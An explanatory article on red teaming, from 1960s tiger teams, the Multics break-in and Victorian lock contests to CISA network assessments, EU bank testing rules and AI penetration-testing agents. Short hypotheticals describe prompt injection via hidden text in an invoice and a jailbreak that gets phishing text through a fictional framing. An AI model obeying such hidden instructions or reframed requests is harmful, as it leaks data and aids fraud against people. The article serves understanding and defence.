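# Red teaming of computer systems and AI models: methods and limits

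## What is red teaming?

Red teaming is the practice of testing a system by attacking it with the owner's permission. A red team is the people or programs that carry out the attack. The team tries to do what a thief or spy would do, then tells the owner how far it got and how, so that the owner can fix the weaknesses. Companies and governments red team computer networks and software, and since the early 2020s developers of AI models have red teamed their models too. The idea comes from military planning. The Washington news station WTOP recounted in 2026 that the US military used designated "enemy" teams during the Cold War to challenge its own strategies and expose weaknesses before a real adversary could.

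### The basic terms

Suppose a company keeps the salaries, home addresses and bank account numbers of its 400 employees on one payroll server. Employees can log in and read only their own payslips, and only two clerks in the finance department can change the account into which a salary is paid. But the programmers made a mistake. The server checks that a person has logged in, but not that the payslip they request is their own, so any employee can read a colleague's. This is a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone break a system's security rules. An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability, such as a short program that requests every payslip in turn and saves the results. Testers often build the exploit even when the flaw looks obvious, because another check sometimes makes a serious-looking flaw impossible to exploit.

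How much the payslip flaw matters depends on which attacker the company is worried about. A threat model describes who the attacker is, what they want, and what they know and can do. A stranger on the internet who has no account would have to steal somebody's password before exploiting the flaw, while a curious employee could exploit it right away.

Before a test starts, the company and the testers agree on its scope, which covers the systems they may test, the methods they may use and the times they may do it. The company might allow attacks on the server and its login page on weekday nights. It might rule out attacks on the bank that makes the payments, deceptive phone calls to the clerks, and any testing in the two days before payday. A real thief would not follow these limits and might well start by calling a clerk.

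The company also decides how much to tell the testers. In white-box testing they have full knowledge of the system's internals, including the program code, so a competent tester might spot the missing check on payslips within an hour. In black-box testing they have access only to the system's inputs and outputs, so they would have to notice that payslips are numbered and think of requesting someone else's. Black-box testing looks more like a real attack, but an attacker who has months to study the target, or who used to work there, may know nearly as much as a white-box tester.

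A penetration test is a time-limited, authorised attempt to break into a defined set of systems and report the flaws. Clark Weissman (1995) called it "a pseudo-enemy attack by a friendly evaluation team" in *Handbook for the Computer Security Certification of Trusted Systems*, a US Navy guide. In the broad sense, then, penetration testers are a red team. But security firms often keep the term for a longer exercise with a goal, such as redirecting one employee's salary without anybody in the company noticing. Such an exercise tests the company's staff and alarms as well as its servers.

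### Other ways of checking a system

Most of the checking in a company involves no attack. A functional test checks that the system does what its designers intended, for example that the right password opens the payslip page and a wrong one does not. The payroll server would pass. Weissman explained that functional tests miss what a penetration test can find because they confirm that security controls behave as specified, while penetration testers look for capabilities that nobody specified and that the developers often do not know about. The testers suppose that a certain flaw exists, work out what would follow, and then check, mostly with pencil and paper and sometimes on the live machine. Weissman called this the flaw hypothesis method.

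A vulnerability scan is cheaper. A program compares the server's software versions and settings with a list of publicly known flaws and reports the matches. It would detect that the company had failed to install last month's update, but probably not the payslip flaw, which exists only in code the company wrote itself. An audit checks whether the company meets a list of requirements, for instance that a manager reviews every three months who may change bank details. The company could meet every requirement and still have the payslip flaw.

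### From Ware to the tiger teams

The practice of attacking computers to test them grew out of computer sharing in the 1960s. Computers were so expensive that many people began using one machine at the same time, each from a separate terminal. Their programs sat in memory together, so a fault or a trick could leak one user's information to another.

Willis Ware presented *Security and Privacy in Computer Systems* (1967) at a computer conference in Atlantic City. He worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US military. Ware assumed that spies would attack shared computers and went through the places where information could leak. An operator could load a doctored version of the supervising program, a maintenance engineer who had learned how the protections worked could rewire the machine around them, and somebody could recover text from the ribbon of a printing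 terminal. He also saw that ordinary checking could not establish that a system was secure, because a large program has so many internal paths that some errors may appear rarely, or only once. Somebody would have to certify that the supervising program was sound, and Ware asked who could do that in a commercial firm, where the owner might have only the manufacturer's word for it.

Later that year the Department of Defense set up a task force with Ware as chairman. Its report, the Defense Science Board's *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970), is commonly known as the Ware report. The task force thought that existing technology could protect a closed system, in which every user had a security clearance and worked at a guarded terminal over protected lines, but not an open one, with uncleared users at unguarded terminals. To certify a system, it wanted a group other than the designers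 to examine each safeguard, estimate the chance that it would fail, and combine the estimates into a figure for the whole system. It also wanted outsiders to carry out some of the tests and, where the information was sensitive enough, "deliberate diagnostic attempts at penetration" without warning. It recommended what was in effect an automatic red team, a program with no more privileges than an ordinary user that would keep trying to break the security rules on the running machine. If the program ever succeeded, the system would withhold all information until somebody had investigated.

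The Air Force took up the question two years later. James Anderson, a consultant who had sat on the Ware task force's technical panel, wrote up the results in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972). By then teams of experts, known as tiger teams, had repeatedly broken into several large operating systems, including IBM's OS/360 and Honeywell's GCOS. Paul Karger and Roger Schell, two Air Force officers, summarised Anderson's findings in a 1974 evaluation, which *Thirty Years Later* (Karger and Schell, 2002) reprinted with a commentary. According to their summary, patches could not make the existing systems secure, and a tiger team could find vulnerabilities in a new system but could not prove that it had none.

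The Anderson study therefore proposed a design in which every attempt by any program to reach any data would have to pass through one small mechanism, the reference monitor. The monitor had to be tamper-proof, impossible to bypass, and small enough for someone to prove it correct. Systems of the time failed the last condition most badly, since they were far too large and tangled for anyone to attempt a proof.

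### The attack on Multics

Karger and Schell attacked Multics, which they considered the most secure operating system then on the market. Its designers at MIT and elsewhere had planned the time-sharing system from 1965 with security as a primary goal. The Air Force wanted to run it in the Pentagon for users with different clearances, and had proposed a project to strengthen it to Honeywell, the manufacturer. Honeywell declined, saying Multics was already secure enough. The Air Force commissioned the attack to show otherwise. The testers therefore had a reason to want flaws, which would have made their opinion alone less credible, but they could demonstrate each break-in on a working machine.

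The work took less than half of one person's time. The two testers aimed to find one vulnerability in the hardware, one in the software and one in the operating procedures. They guessed at a weakness, confirmed it, and perfected the attack on a Multics machine at an Air Force base in Rome, New York, before using it on the machine at MIT. They tried to behave as a foreign agent would, reading or changing protected data without the staff noticing, and they did no lasting harm. They kept their exploits in a safe approved for Top Secret papers and held back publication until Honeywell had repaired the flaws they described. They had no privileged accounts on the MIT machine, but they had the source code, as did every other user there, so in modern terms this was a white-box test.

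To test the hardware, they ran a program that attempted one forbidden operation a minute, for 1,100 hours spread over a year. No component failed. But while experimenting, they found a particular arrangement of instructions that made the processor skip its check on access rights. Honeywell told them informally that an engineering change at MIT had introduced the error, and that engineers had made the same change on all the other machines.

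Karger and Schell had planned to find one vulnerability in the software, but found three. Multics checked every request that an ordinary program passed to its privileged core. One flaw let a user construct a request that pointed to permitted data when Multics checked it and to forbidden data when the core acted on it a moment later. Another arose because the designers, to save time, had moved a privileged routine out of the core into the part of the system where users' programs ran. The third came from an old assumption about a register (a small store inside the processor). The designers had dropped the assumption and begun to search the core for code that still relied on it, but never finished. Karger and Schell guessed that the search was incomplete and found such code.

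With these tools, the two quickly got past the procedures. They could impersonate any user, including the system administrator. They copied the password file and reset the dates that were supposed to show when someone had altered a file. They also planted a trap door, a hidden piece of code that opened the system to anyone who supplied a secret key. By an estimate they called conservative, the break-ins took 257 hours of work and $1,560 of computer time.

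The software attacks that had worked on Honeywell's old machine were impossible on its successor, the 6180. The testers examined the 6180 briefly and found new ones, including one they had working less than five hours after discovering it. In September 1973 they used it to put an unauthorised message on the operator's console at Honeywell's plant in Phoenix. Honeywell did not identify the cause until March 1974.

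In 1974 Karger and Schell concluded that Multics was not secure, though it was better than its competitors and could serve users who all held at least a Secret clearance. Open use would require rebuilding it around a small core that could be proven correct. They did not claim to have found most of the flaws. Their search was neither exhaustive nor systematic, and they left whole areas of the system unexamined.

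Looking back in 2002, Karger and Schell thought that security had got worse. They saw few new kinds of vulnerability, and commercial products that lacked protections Multics had in the early 1970s. The Air Force had cancelled the rebuilding project in 1976. Karger and Schell also disclosed that Honeywell had unknowingly shipped the Pentagon another trap door, which they had placed in the software for the 6180 and made harmless. The 1974 report had hinted at this trap door, but nobody found it until about a year later, during an intensive security audit at General Motors.

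For this reason Karger and Schell harshly criticized testing by friendly hackers, calling it "utterly useless" against malicious code that waits for a key the testers do not know. The key to the first trap door was 72 bits long, and a tester who tried a billion keys a second would need about 150,000 years to try them all. Reading the source code would not have helped either, since they had altered only the compiled program. They did not reject penetration testing altogether, and Karger was working for an ethical hacking group at IBM when they wrote. In their view it finds some classes of flaw for repair, but a team's failure to find flaws does not show that there are none.

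### The term passes to AI models

The term "red teaming" took on a broader meaning when AI developers borrowed it from computer security. In AI, it covers testing both whether an outsider can subvert a system and whether the system will help someone do something dangerous. Both kinds of test concern safeguards, which are measures meant to stop an AI model from producing forbidden output or taking forbidden actions. Examples include training the model to refuse certain requests and using a separate program to screen its answers.

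Suppose the company connects a language model, a program trained on a great deal of text to produce text, to the payroll server to answer the clerks' questions. An outsider sends an invoice with hidden text that tells the model to forward the salary list to an outside address. When a clerk asks the model to summarise the invoice, it follows the hidden instruction. This is called prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in material an AI model reads make it act against its user's intent. Ware would have recognised the problem, since an unauthorised person gets information through a flaw in the machine.

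Harmful output is further from the older practice, because the attacker may be a paying customer who doesn't break into anything. For example, a user asks a public chatbot to write a message that will trick payroll clerks into changing an employee's bank details. The chatbot refuses, but it writes the message when he rewords the request as a scene in a novel. This is a jailbreak, an input with which a user gets an AI model to do what its safeguards forbid. The user is the attacker here, whereas in the invoice case the user was the victim, and the harm falls on people who have never used the chatbot.

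Weissman's description of a flaw as a capability that nobody specified fits AI models rather well, because a model acquires its abilities in training rather than from a specification its developers write. Karger and Schell could read the program they tested, but even a white-box tester of a model finds billions of numbers instead. The security rules fit less well because it can be harder to tell when a model has broken one. Two testers will agree on whether a stranger has read a payslip, but they may disagree on whether a page of chemistry gives any real help towards a weapon. A test for harmful output therefore needs a rule for scoring answers before anyone can count the failures.

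## Why test a security system to failure?

Engineers who build aircraft, bridges and cars learn a lot by loading a specimen until it breaks. A common argument for red teaming is that people who build security systems should also test them to failure.

### Breaking a wing

Aircraft designers start from the limit load, the greatest load they expect an aircraft to meet in service. They multiply it by a safety factor to get the ultimate load, which the structure must also bear. The *Factor of safety* rule in the US Code of Federal Regulations sets this factor at 1.5. According to the journalist Dominic Gates, engineers testing a structure must raise the forces to ultimate load and hold them there for at least three seconds. In one such test, of Boeing's 777X, the load matched a manoeuvre in which the pilot would feel 3.75 times the force of gravity, compared with at most 1.3 times in normal flight.

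In 1995 Boeing took the second 777 off its assembly line and bent the wings in a computer-controlled rig. The rig applied half a million pounds of force to each wing, according to Boeing's *777 Full Scale Static Testing, January 1995*. The wings had to hold 150% of the limit load. Boeing could have stopped there, as it later did with the complete 787, but it continued until the wings broke at 154%, according to Boeing's *Ultimate Load Test of 777 Wing, 1995*.

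The safety margin is the gap between the load engineers expect a structure to bear and the load at which it fails. Here it was 54% of the limit load. If Boeing had stopped the test at 150%, it would have known that the wings could hold at least that much, but not whether they would fail at 151% or 200%. Failure at 200% would also have been disappointing, because extra strength usually means extra metal, which airlines would have paid to carry on every flight. The break just above the target suggested that the engineers had calculated well.

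Engineers also want to know where a structure breaks. In November 2008 Boeing destroyed a wing box, the beam that carries the wing, from the 787, whose wings are made of composite material instead of aluminium. FlightGlobal reported that Boeing raised the load in steps to 130% of the limit load and then steadily until the box failed, somewhere above 150%, though Boeing did not disclose the exact figure. Mark Jenks, who led the aircraft's development, said the box failed where the engineers expected. He told Air & Space Magazine's *Then & Now* that certification rests on "analysis supported by test". Engineers cannot test every combination of speed, weight and gust in a rig, so they rely on calculations for most of them. A break at the predicted place gives them a reason to trust those calculations.

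Sometimes the structure gives way somewhere else. In 2009 a test of a complete 787 airframe exposed a weakness where the wing meets the body. A Boeing manager described the area as a few square inches, but Aerospace Testing International reported that engineers had to fit reinforcements at 34 places along the join. The aircraft passed at ultimate load in March 2010. The wing box test had probably missed the problem because it tested only one part of the aircraft, mounted in a rig.

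A one-day strength test doesn't show how a structure will age, either. Boeing's *777 Quality Information* describes the company's separate fatigue test of the 777, in which 100 hydraulic actuators simulated taxiing, gusts and changes in cabin pressure. The test lasted until 1997.

Crash testers destroy cars too, but they usually decide in advance how severe the crash will be. In the US government's frontal test, a car hits a rigid wall at 35 miles an hour with dummies in the front seats. Testers rate the car by measuring the forces on the dummies' heads, chests and legs. They don't keep raising the speed until the crash would have killed a person.

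### When one broken specimen is enough

Boeing has delivered well over a thousand 777s, and passengers trust their wings partly because Boeing bent the wings of one test aircraft until they broke in 1995. That trust is reasonable if five conditions hold.

First, engineers can measure the load. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Strength and deformation* (2010) requires them to check their load calculation methods against flight measurements, unless they can show that the methods are reliable. If the methods were unreliable, 154% might be a percentage of the wrong load.

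Second, the strain on a wing rises smoothly with load, and a wing that holds a load of 150 will also hold 149 and 120. Engineers can therefore test at a few loads and work out what happens between them.

Third, the specimens are alike. The second 777 can stand in for the thousandth because Boeing builds both to the same drawings and tolerances and checks that it has followed them.

Fourth, the load does not adapt to the design. Air loads shift as a wing bends, and engineers have to account for this, but a gust is no more likely to strike a weak joint than a strong one. Boeing's announcement of where the wings had broken did not make gusts more likely to strike there.

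Fifth, the specimen behaves the same in the test as in use. Aluminium does, but a machine that contains software may not. In 2015 US regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test and run more cleanly during it. The laboratory readings were accurate, but they did not predict emissions on the road, where some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

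An attack on a computer system probably does not meet all of these conditions. But the comparison with aircraft wings is only part of the case for attacking one's own system, and much of that case is older than aircraft.

### What designers miss

Auguste Kerckhoffs told a story about the French war ministry in *La cryptographie militaire*, an 1883 article on army ciphers. During the Russo-Turkish war of the 1870s, an enciphered dispatch from a military attaché arrived on a Sunday, when the head of the cipher office was away. The minister did not know the key, so he asked a staff officer, who was his son, to try to read the dispatch without it. The officer succeeded within a few hours.

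A deliberate attack would have shown the minister earlier what he discovered by accident. Kerckhoffs was amazed that professors recommended wartime ciphers that an experienced codebreaker could solve within an hour. He blamed their confidence partly on the lack of serious work on codebreaking. One general had declared that ciphers that keep switching alphabets were unreadable, or nearly so, but Kerckhoffs promised a new method for solving the most common ones.

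Designers are poorly placed to find weaknesses in their own systems, since they have already dealt with the attacks they could think of. It helps to test a system as a rival would. Hobbs and Dodd's *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks* (1853) describes how the American lockmaker Newell picked a competitor's lock to embarrass him, then used the same technique to open his own supposedly unpickable lock. Newell added further obstacles, and another inventor added more. Someone still picked a lock that had all of these obstacles, on the door of the US Treasury in Washington.

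### The lock controversy of 1851

Alfred Hobbs, the co-author of that book, came to London in 1851 to represent Newell's company at the Great Exhibition. Two English locks were reputed to be impossible to pick. Bramah's company had for decades displayed a padlock in its Piccadilly shop window and offered 200 guineas to anyone who could open it. Chubb's lock contained a detector that caught if an intruder lifted one of the moving parts too high, which revealed the attempt.

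Hobbs announced that he would attack a Chubb lock on the door of a strong room in Westminster. He invited the company to watch, but it sent nobody. On 22 July, before eleven witnesses, he opened the lock in 25 minutes and relocked it in seven, without tripping the detector. Three arbitrators had the Bramah padlock sealed between boards so that Hobbs could reach only the keyhole, and they gave him 30 days to open it. He opened it after 51 hours of work over 16 days.

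Hobbs kept the lock's mechanism under pressure and felt which part resisted, so he could solve the lock piece by piece. People who thought these locks safe had often pointed to the number of combinations. The Bramah padlock had 18 sliders that all had to stand at the right depth at once, and a thief who tried one setting after another would have needed many lifetimes. That arithmetic was correct, but Hobbs's method didn't require trying every combination. The method wasn't new, either. The *Encyclopaedia Britannica* had described it about twenty years earlier, along with an improvement to the Bramah lock that was supposed to have defeated it.

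Bramah's company paid the reward under protest. It objected that nobody had watched Hobbs at work, and that he had screwed an apparatus to the wood around the padlock, which a burglar could not do to an iron door without being discovered. The Exhibition's jury also doubted that a lock was insecure just because somebody had picked it under conditions a thief would rarely have. Hobbs and Dodd replied by quoting a lecture in which Chubb described how burglars watched a house for a long time, bribed the servants and had false keys made. This shows that burglars were patient, but not that they could spend 51 undisturbed hours at a keyhole. A burglar with a copied key also has no reason to pick the lock.

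Still, Bramah learned that the padlock it had used for decades to advertise its workmanship was badly made. The company had not taken the lock apart for many years. When it did so after the award, it found iron sliders instead of steel ones, a keyhole three times too large and a barrel about half the proper length. The company offered these defects as a reason to trust its newer locks, and they do make the old padlock weaker evidence about the others.

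The historian David Churchill (2015), in *The spectacle of security*, traced lock-picking contests from 1817 to 1867. Lockmakers liked them because customers could not judge a lock's security by looking at it, and rivals had a strong commercial reason to attack hard. The results were usually disputed. Hobbs exposed real flaws, and inventors responded with many patent applications in the 1850s, several for designs meant to block his method. Burglars, however, seldom picked good locks. The safe-maker George Price looked into 36 safe-breakings in the 1860s and found that thieves had picked the lock in only two. In 1865 a gang robbed a City of London jeweller by hammering wedges into the frame of his safe until they could wrench the door open. Churchill suggested that the contests had kept makers busy with locks while they neglected safes.

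### Who benefits from secrecy

Some people worried that Hobbs's success would educate criminals. *The Times* feared that a taste for lock-picking would spread among the wrong class of person. Hobbs and Dodd answered that "rogues are very keen in their profession" and already knew more than a book could teach them. They argued that dishonest people would be the first to use a weakness, so honest people needed to hear about it.

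This argument is strongest where the owner has no other way to learn of a weakness. A burglar can buy a lock and practise picking it at home, but a banker who owns the same lock probably never tries, and without a published test he may discover the weakness only after a theft. However, Hobbs sold competing locks and had an interest in publicity, and the evidence about the effect of his disclosure is ambiguous. Churchill quotes a Wolverhampton newspaper which reported, two years after Hobbs had made his method famous, that there was no known robbery by the picking of a Chubb lock. Chubb was a local company, so the newspaper may have been biased in its favour. If the report was right, the publicity did little harm, but the weakness may not have mattered much either. Publishing a flaw in software can be riskier, since one exploit may work on thousands of machines at once.

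For ciphers, Kerckhoffs had a more practical objection to secrecy. The second of his six requirements for a military cipher was that the system must not need to be secret and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. He used "system" to mean the tables, codebooks and machines. The key, the short piece of information that two correspondents agree on, must stay secret, but they can change it. An army that relies on a secret codebook has to give copies to many officers, and may lose one in any engagement. Kerckhoffs thought this risk was enough reason to condemn the codebook the French army was using.

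Cryptographers call this requirement Kerckhoffs's principle. Designers must assume that the enemy has a copy of the design, but they do not have to publish it. Kerckhoffs himself went further and thought the army should accept only a system that its schools could teach openly, even if neighbouring countries copied it.

### Choosing a cipher by attacking it

The US government chose its current standard cipher in public. In 1997 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited cryptographers from any country to propose a replacement for the Data Encryption Standard, whose key had become too short. The following year it published 15 candidate designs and asked everybody to attack them. Many of the attackers had entered ciphers of their own, so, like Hobbs, they had a motive to break their rivals' designs. Cryptographers found a weakness in Magenta, Deutsche Telekom's entry,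 at the conference where its designers presented it. NIST named five finalists in 1999. In 2000 it chose Rijndael, by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, which became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in 2001.

No one broke the full version of any finalist, so cryptographers compared their strength by attacking weakened versions with fewer rounds of scrambling. Rijndael uses ten rounds with its shortest key, and the best attacks published during the contest broke versions with six or seven. Serpent, another finalist, had 32 rounds, and attacks reached about nine. The remaining rounds are a rough safety margin. NIST considered Serpent's margin larger, but it thought Rijndael's was adequate and valued Rijndael's speed on many kinds of equipment.

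This is perhaps the closest security testing comes to the 777 wing test, though the resemblance is loose. Boeing's engineers could calculate how much strength another millimetre of metal would add, but cryptographers are less sure how much security another round adds, because somebody may think of an attack that breaks several more rounds at once.

The AES contest nevertheless gave better grounds for trust than the challenge in Bramah's shop window. The padlock had been on show for decades with its reward unclaimed, but Churchill found only one attempt on it before Hobbs, by a mechanic who failed after a week in 1817. In the AES contest, specialists from many countries attacked the same published designs for more than two years and reported how far they got.

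### Three aims

An organisation may attack its own system to find flaws it can fix, to estimate how strong the system is, or to train the people who defend it. Each purpose calls for a different kind of test, so it helps to decide on the purpose before the test starts.

If the company with the payroll server wants to find flaws, it should give the testers the program code, point them to the riskiest parts and let them move on as soon as they have confirmed a problem. It can also warn its staff, so that they don't waste time responding to the test as if it were a real attack. If the testers find the payslip flaw, the company can repair it, so the test is useful even if they miss other flaws.

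Estimating strength is more demanding because the company needs a record of both failed and successful attempts, along with the testers' hours, skills and tools. Even then, a successful attack gives only an upper limit on the time, money, skill or computation an attacker needs to break the system. Hobbs took 51 hours to open the padlock, but he had nearly opened it on his fifth visit, when a tool slipped. Once he had made a stronger tool, he needed only an hour or two. Studying how one 777 wing broke would not lower the load needed to break a second, but what an attacker learns from one attempt can make the next one easier.

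Kerckhoffs noticed the same problem with ciphers. Some officers thought a cipher only had to resist for three or four hours, because most battlefield orders are out of date by then. He objected that a message from a besieged town may matter for much longer. And even if the first message takes three hours to break, an enemy who has worked out its key can immediately read every other message that uses it.

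To train its staff, the company may prefer an attack it already understands. It could give the testers a clerk's password, have them try to redirect one employee's salary, and see whether the finance department notices and whom it calls. The testers may learn nothing new about the server. Kerckhoffs had a similar purpose when he urged the army to teach its officers codebreaking, so that they would stop making mistakes that reveal the key of even a good cipher.

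The same test result can be good or bad news. If the testers get in within two days and a clerk raises the alarm ten minutes later, the training has gone well, and the company has a flaw to repair. But the result doesn't show that a thief would also need two days, unless the testers tried as hard as a thief would and started with no more help.

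## How are organisations and networks attacked for a test?

Suppose the company with the payroll server hires a security firm for a full red team exercise. The testers have to redirect one employee's salary without anybody noticing. They start with no account and no inside knowledge, and this time they may send deceptive emails.

### From permission to report

The testers need the owner's permission before they start, because almost everything they do would otherwise be a crime. The two sides use the company's threat model and a list of its systems to draw up a signed scope, a set of rules and a list of the few employees who will know about the test. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which runs red team assessments on request, calls these employees trusted agents. The testers can phone the trusted agents if a server crashes, and the trusted agents can stop the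 exercise. The rules also set out how the testers will prove that they reached the goal. To avoid leaving a real employee unpaid, the company adds a fictitious one to the payroll, and the testers may redirect only that salary.

Next, the testers collect information about the company that any outsider can find. Staff profiles on networking sites give names and job titles, a job advert may mention which accounting software the company uses, and public internet records list some of its servers. After a week or so, the testers have a rough map of the company and a short list of likely ways in. Real attackers often have plenty of time for this stage, though a client on a tight budget may want to cut it from the test.

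The testers then work through the list until something gives them control of one ordinary computer or account, called a foothold. They often get one by phishing (sending a deceptive email). A warehouse worker opens an attachment, and the testers can now use his laptop remotely. His account has no access to other people's pay, so the foothold is of little use by itself.

From the laptop they look for a way to extend their access, such as a password in a file, a server that nobody has updated, or an account with more rights than its owner needs. Each find may give them access to more machines, where they look again. On a Windows network they usually want the domain controller, the server that manages everyone's accounts, because whoever controls it can log in almost anywhere. CISA (2023) described an assessment of a large organisation in which phishing emails gave the team access to two computers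 at separate sites and then a third. From the third, the team moved to a badly configured server, then to the domain controller, and from there to machines at several other sites.

Once the testers have enough access, they try to reach the target. In the payroll exercise, they log in as a clerk and change the fictitious employee's bank details. Testers don't always get this far. At the same large organisation, according to CISA, a login that required a second proof of identity kept the team out of one sensitive system. The team ran out of time before it could finish a workable plan for another, though a criminal could have kept trying.

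During the exercise, the testers log what they do and when, and afterwards they compare the log with the company's records. For each action, they check whether any system recorded it, whether it triggered an alert, and whether anyone read the alert and responded. In its longest assessments, CISA gives the defenders no notice and measures how long an intruder could stay on the network. At one US federal agency in 2023, nobody noticed the team for five months, according to ITPro's *CISA breached a federal agency as part of its red team program*.

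If the defenders notice nothing, the testers can deliberately make more noise, raising it step by step to see how much it takes to trigger an alert. CISA's team made more noise at the large organisation and still got no response.

The final report explains how the testers got from the outside to the target, what the defenders saw, and what the company should fix first. The testers also remove the tools and accounts they created. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes an assessment in which the red team got in through a remote-control program that an earlier security test had left on a web server.

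After the repairs, the testers return and repeat the steps that worked. If the steps now fail, the company knows that this route is closed, though it has learned little about other routes. A retest is useful only after a repair, and repairs can be slow. The federal agency took over two weeks to install an available patch after CISA's team told it which unpatched machine they had used to get in.

### Borrowing an attacker's methods

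Testers and defenders can compare notes more easily if they use the same names for the steps of an attack. Many take the names from ATT&CK, a public catalogue maintained by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. It sorts attackers' behaviour into tactics and techniques. A tactic is a goal, such as getting into a network or moving between machines, and a technique is a way of reaching it, such as phishing to get in. Each technique has a number and a page with examples from real intrusions and advice on detection.

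Testers also use the ATT&CK catalogue for adversary emulation, which means imitating a particular criminal group or spy agency. They look up the techniques that analysts have seen the group use and carry them out in a similar order. A company worried about a particular gang of payroll fraudsters can test its defences against that gang's usual methods. But ATT&CK contains only techniques that someone has noticed and reported, and the gang may do something different next time.

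A company that can detect one kind of phishing email may still miss others, so detecting one version of a technique is not enough to tick it off. CISA (2024) found a related problem at the federal agency, where looking for the signs of known attacks made it harder for defenders to detect other methods.

Breaking into a network can take weeks, and in a company of 400 people somebody will probably click on a malicious link eventually. Many tests therefore skip this stage. In an "assumed breach" test, the testers start with an ordinary account or laptop that the company gives them. They can spend all their time on what an intruder could do inside the network, but the company doesn't learn how hard it is to get in.

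In purple teaming, the attackers (the red team) and the defenders (the blue team) work together openly. The attackers carry out one technique, and the defenders check whether they detected it. If they didn't, they adjust their alarms and ask the attackers to repeat it. The defenders learn quickly this way, but the exercise doesn't show whether they would have noticed the attack without warning. CISA's no-notice assessments end with a stage of this kind.

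### One attack, two organisations

In August 2026 CISA published an account of two assessments it had run at the same time, one at an unnamed government services organisation and the other at an unnamed water utility. CISA used nearly identical methods in both, according to WaterISAC's *CISA's Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026).

At the government organisation, the testers found a web application that still had its default passwords and used it to send emails from an internal address, as the security news site IntelFusions explained in *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026). These emails gave them access to four workstations. Badly chosen default settings then let them pose as privileged users and take over the domain, the system of accounts that covers the whole organisation. They reached the systems the organisation considered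 most sensitive and its cloud services, where they read the security team's email to check whether anyone had noticed them.

Starks (2026) reported in *Water sector passes, government sector fails* that the security team had received alerts of low and medium severity but had not responded to them. The team had missed the real alerts among thousands of false alarms, some of them rated higher. IntelFusions added that the organisation had several security teams, which used different products and could not see each other's consoles. In one exchange that the testers read, defenders investigating a server could not establish who owned it or what it did, so they closed the alert as a false positive. They needed an up-to-date list of servers and owners, and somebody with the authority to disconnect a machine while they were still unsure about it. A better detection product would probably not have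 helped them.

At the water utility, three employees clicked on a malicious link. The defenders cut off all three workstations within 20 minutes, and one of them within two. CISA then switched to an assumed breach, in which the trusted agents gave the testers a machine with the access they would have had if nobody had caught them. From there the testers took over this domain too, helped by a password left readable in a configuration file. They reached a machine that controls access to the industrial equipment network, where the defenders caught them again.

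Starks's headline was that the water sector had passed and the government sector had failed, but one organisation in each is too few to support that conclusion. Paganini (2026), in *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*, treated both organisations as defeated, although the utility stopped the intrusion that CISA started from outside. The loss of its domain shows what an intruder could do after getting past its defenders, but not how likely an intruder is to get past them.

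The utility shared some of the government organisation's flaws. Neither had a procedure for cancelling stolen login tokens, the digital passes that keep a user logged in to a cloud service. An intruder with such a token may be able to stay in the cloud service after the defenders disconnect the infected computer.

### Tests that banks have to undergo

The two organisations in CISA's report had asked for their tests. Many large financial firms in the European Union have no choice.

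In 2014 the Bank of England introduced CBEST, the model for what regulators call threat-led penetration testing. Intelligence specialists study who might want to attack a particular bank and how they would do it. Testers then act out those scenarios against the bank's live systems. The European Central Bank followed in 2018 with TIBER-EU, a similar framework that national authorities could adopt. Despite the name, this kind of testing is closer to a long red team exercise than to an ordinary penetration test.

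The EU made such tests compulsory through the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. Firms selected by their authority must be tested at least every three years, unless the authority sets a different interval. The test must include live systems that support the firm's critical functions, such as payments. DORA required regulators to base the detailed standards on TIBER-EU, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *European Commission adopts Delegated Regulation on RTS on threat-led penetration testing* (2025).

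Those standards are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025). Under its criteria, the firms chosen are mainly the largest banks and the companies that markets and payments depend on. A small control team inside the firm manages the test and keeps it secret from the defenders. An outside provider supplies the intelligence about likely attackers. The attack must last at least 12 weeks. If the testers get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as a working account, so that they don't spend the remaining weeks trying to get in. Afterwards the attackers and defenders go through the attack together in a purple team exercise.

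A bank may use its own employees as testers under certain conditions, but it must hire outsiders for every third test. The most important banks, which the European Central Bank supervises directly, must always use outsiders. These rules seem sensible because an employee may find it awkward to embarrass a colleague and already knows things an outside attacker would have to discover.

At the end, the authority confirms in writing that the test met the requirements, so a bank that operates in several countries does not have to repeat it in each one. This confirmation does not certify that the bank is secure. Because the detailed results stay confidential, outsiders cannot easily judge how much the tests achieve for their considerable cost.

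### How much another tester would have found

A red team's report lists only what that team found, and companies rarely pay several teams to attack the same network separately, so there is little evidence about how much one team misses. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) provided some in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*. They recruited ten professionals to attack a large research university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines. Each professional received $2,000 and an account with a student's permissions, and could do up to ten hours of active work over four days.

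All ten professionals found at least one critical flaw, which gave them control of a system. Each reported between 3 and 13 valid findings, for a total of 69, but these covered only 49 different flaws. Two flaws appeared in most of the reports, and most of the others appeared in only one or two. If the university had hired only one of the two most productive people, it would have learned of about a quarter of the flaws that the group found.

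When testers' findings overlap little, there are probably more flaws that none of them found. Biologists use similar reasoning to estimate how many fish live in a lake. Suppose two testers each find ten flaws, and two of these are on both lists. The second tester found a fifth of the flaws on the first tester's list. If he also found about a fifth of all the flaws in the network, the network has about 50, of which the two testers together have found 18.

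The estimate assumes that the testers work independently and that every flaw is equally easy to find. In practice, some flaws are much easier to find than others and appear on both lists, so the true total may be higher. It may be lower if the testers looked in different places, which they could hardly avoid with only ten hours on a network of 8,000 machines. With more time, their lists would probably have overlapped more. Lin and colleagues noted that most penetration tests take one to two weeks.

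They also ran AI agents on the same network. An agent is a language model that runs commands, reads the results and decides what to do next. They built one called ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model hands out tasks to other models and a checker tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it. One version came second overall, with 9 of its 11 findings valid. Another, which used OpenAI's GPT-5, had 6 of 11 valid and ranked above half of the professionals. Findings earned credit for technical difficulty as well as seriousness, whereas ordinary penetration testers tend to favour the easiest way in.

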